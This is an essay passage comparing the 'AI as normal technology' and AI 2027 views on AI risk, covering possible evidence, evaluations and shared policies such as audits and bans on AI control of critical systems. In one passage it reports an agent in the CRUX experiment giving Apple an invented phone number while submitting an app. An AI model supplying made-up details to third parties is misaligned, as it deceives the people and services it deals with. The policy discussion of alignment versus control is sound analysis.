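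The events of 2026 fit Yudkowsky's claim about smoke better than his claim about embarrassment, because the signs that alarmed some people left others arguing about metaphors and expertise. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) says safety concerns took over public discussion of AI in September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Sinha counts at least one such wave a year since 2023 and thinks that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for trusting the warnings of Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger because the two build the technology. Hubinger had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%.

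The students in the experiment stayed put because nobody else moved, but many people have publicly shown alarm about AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This alarm has not persuaded the rest that there is an emergency.

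Testers could try to design a test in advance that would warn of dangerous capabilities. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* says that a strong enough performance on such a test would have to be compelling evidence that the system could cause serious harm. Meeting that standard would probably take harder and more relevant tasks than current tests include, as well as deliberate attempts to find the limits of what a model can do. Governments and companies would also have to agree beforehand on how they would respond to a high score, because otherwise the score would only lead to more disagreement.

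### Observations that could tell the views apart

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the Asterisk essay that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. Counting from the essay's publication, that means by late 2035. The concession is clear, but this decisive evidence can't help anyone prepare, because it would be the arrival of strong AGI itself.

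They give less weight to earlier signs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, which concerns how slowly society absorbs AI. Narayanan's July 2026 talk extends this to AI that builds its own successor. He thinks companies could achieve some version of that in the lab without suddenly putting people out of work. He separates self-improvement, humanlike intelligence, economic transformation and superintelligence, and denies that any one of them implies another. He still allows that self-improvement might prove his framework wrong. So he would not treat the event that the *AI 2027* team is watching for as decisive until its effects spread outside the lab.

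How quickly those effects spread would be a better test. Toner and colleagues identify two things that researchers can start measuring now. One is *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data an AI system needs to learn a new task. The other is how often it must learn by trial and error in the real world, as in drug trials, which take years however clever the researcher is. If AI systems that are good at AI research can learn chemistry or logistics from a few examples and practise in simulation, their effects could spread quickly. If each industry has to supply large amounts of its own data, the delay will give governments time to respond.

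Reliability is another measure. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but it would have to check the second constantly. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. That supports his explanation of why businesses adopt AI slowly. A sudden jump in reliability would be much stronger evidence against his view than another record benchmark score.

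Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that others can check before 2035. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. There may already be evidence against the second prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say their prediction still holds. A study of people talked into buying something they later regretted would test the prediction more directly.

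The evidence so far on the research ladder is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but the design is good because the judges had already spent months on the same problems and the agents couldn't look up the answers. If judges began to accept most such results, that would be evidence that AI was reaching the upper rungs.

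The joint essay ended with a promise of shared metrics. The nearest thing so far is CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues launched in April 2026 to test AI agents on long, messy real-world tasks. Its 17 researchers have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them co-wrote *AI 2027*. Two of them, Helen Toner and Steve Newman, helped organise the CSET workshop.

Their first agent had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. It developed and submitted the app in 45 minutes for about $25, then spent most of the remaining $975 or so checking every five minutes, for ten days, whether Apple had approved it. It lost track of its login details and gave Apple an invented phone number, but Apple accepted the app. The researchers had warned Apple a month before publishing, since spammers could use the same method to submit thousands of apps.

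This was a useful warning to Apple but is weak evidence about 2035, because both sides had said that AI might do hard things well and still make silly mistakes. Each test would distinguish better between the two views if the researchers first invited both sides to publish forecasts of the result and chose tasks where those forecasts differed.

Even clear evidence about how fast AI is progressing would not settle whether it will cause a catastrophe. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026), Shapira debates the podcast host Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist of the same surname). Narayanan expects self-improving AI within a year, sooner than many worried people do, but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He thinks competition and the cost of data centres will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. He also expects events far stranger than the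 Hugging Face break-in, so they are unlikely to change his mind, and if he really means zero, Bayes' rule implies that no evidence could.

### Policies that need not wait

The two teams agreed on policy more readily than on the future. In the Asterisk essay, they accept that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for any company rapidly improving its AI in secret.

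A person can support all this without expecting a catastrophe. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of at least 48 million lives, and one sceptic in the 2023 project called even a 1% risk too high. That is enough to justify cheap measures such as audits. It is a weaker case for a long international halt to AI development, which might be worthwhile if the risk were 25% but not 1%.

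Some of the shared policies would also produce the evidence that the dispute lacks. Toner and colleagues note that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish about automated research. Companies could report the size of the tasks they give to AI, how often people step in, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. The workshop's participants broadly favoured more openness but disagreed about how much the law should require. Some with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally with officials. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share.

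Fist and colleagues, who include another organiser of the workshop, offer 23 "low-regret" policies, roughly those worth having even if AI research doesn't become fully automated. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains that several would make companies disclose more about automated research, including accidents. Building the capacity to slow AI research could also be low-regret, since it costs much less than slowing the research. People who disagree about whether AI needs slowing in 2028 might still agree to have the means ready, although a sceptic could reasonably worry that a government able to slow AI research will be tempted to do it.

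The agreement may not last as AI improves. The *AI 2027* team expects other methods of control to fail once AI becomes far more capable than people, so they consider solving alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think those other methods can provide much of the control needed. The two sides also support the ban on AI control of critical systems for different reasons. The *AI 2027* team might eventually let AI make important decisions, once someone had rigorously shown that it was aligned or under adequate control. In his July talk, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned.
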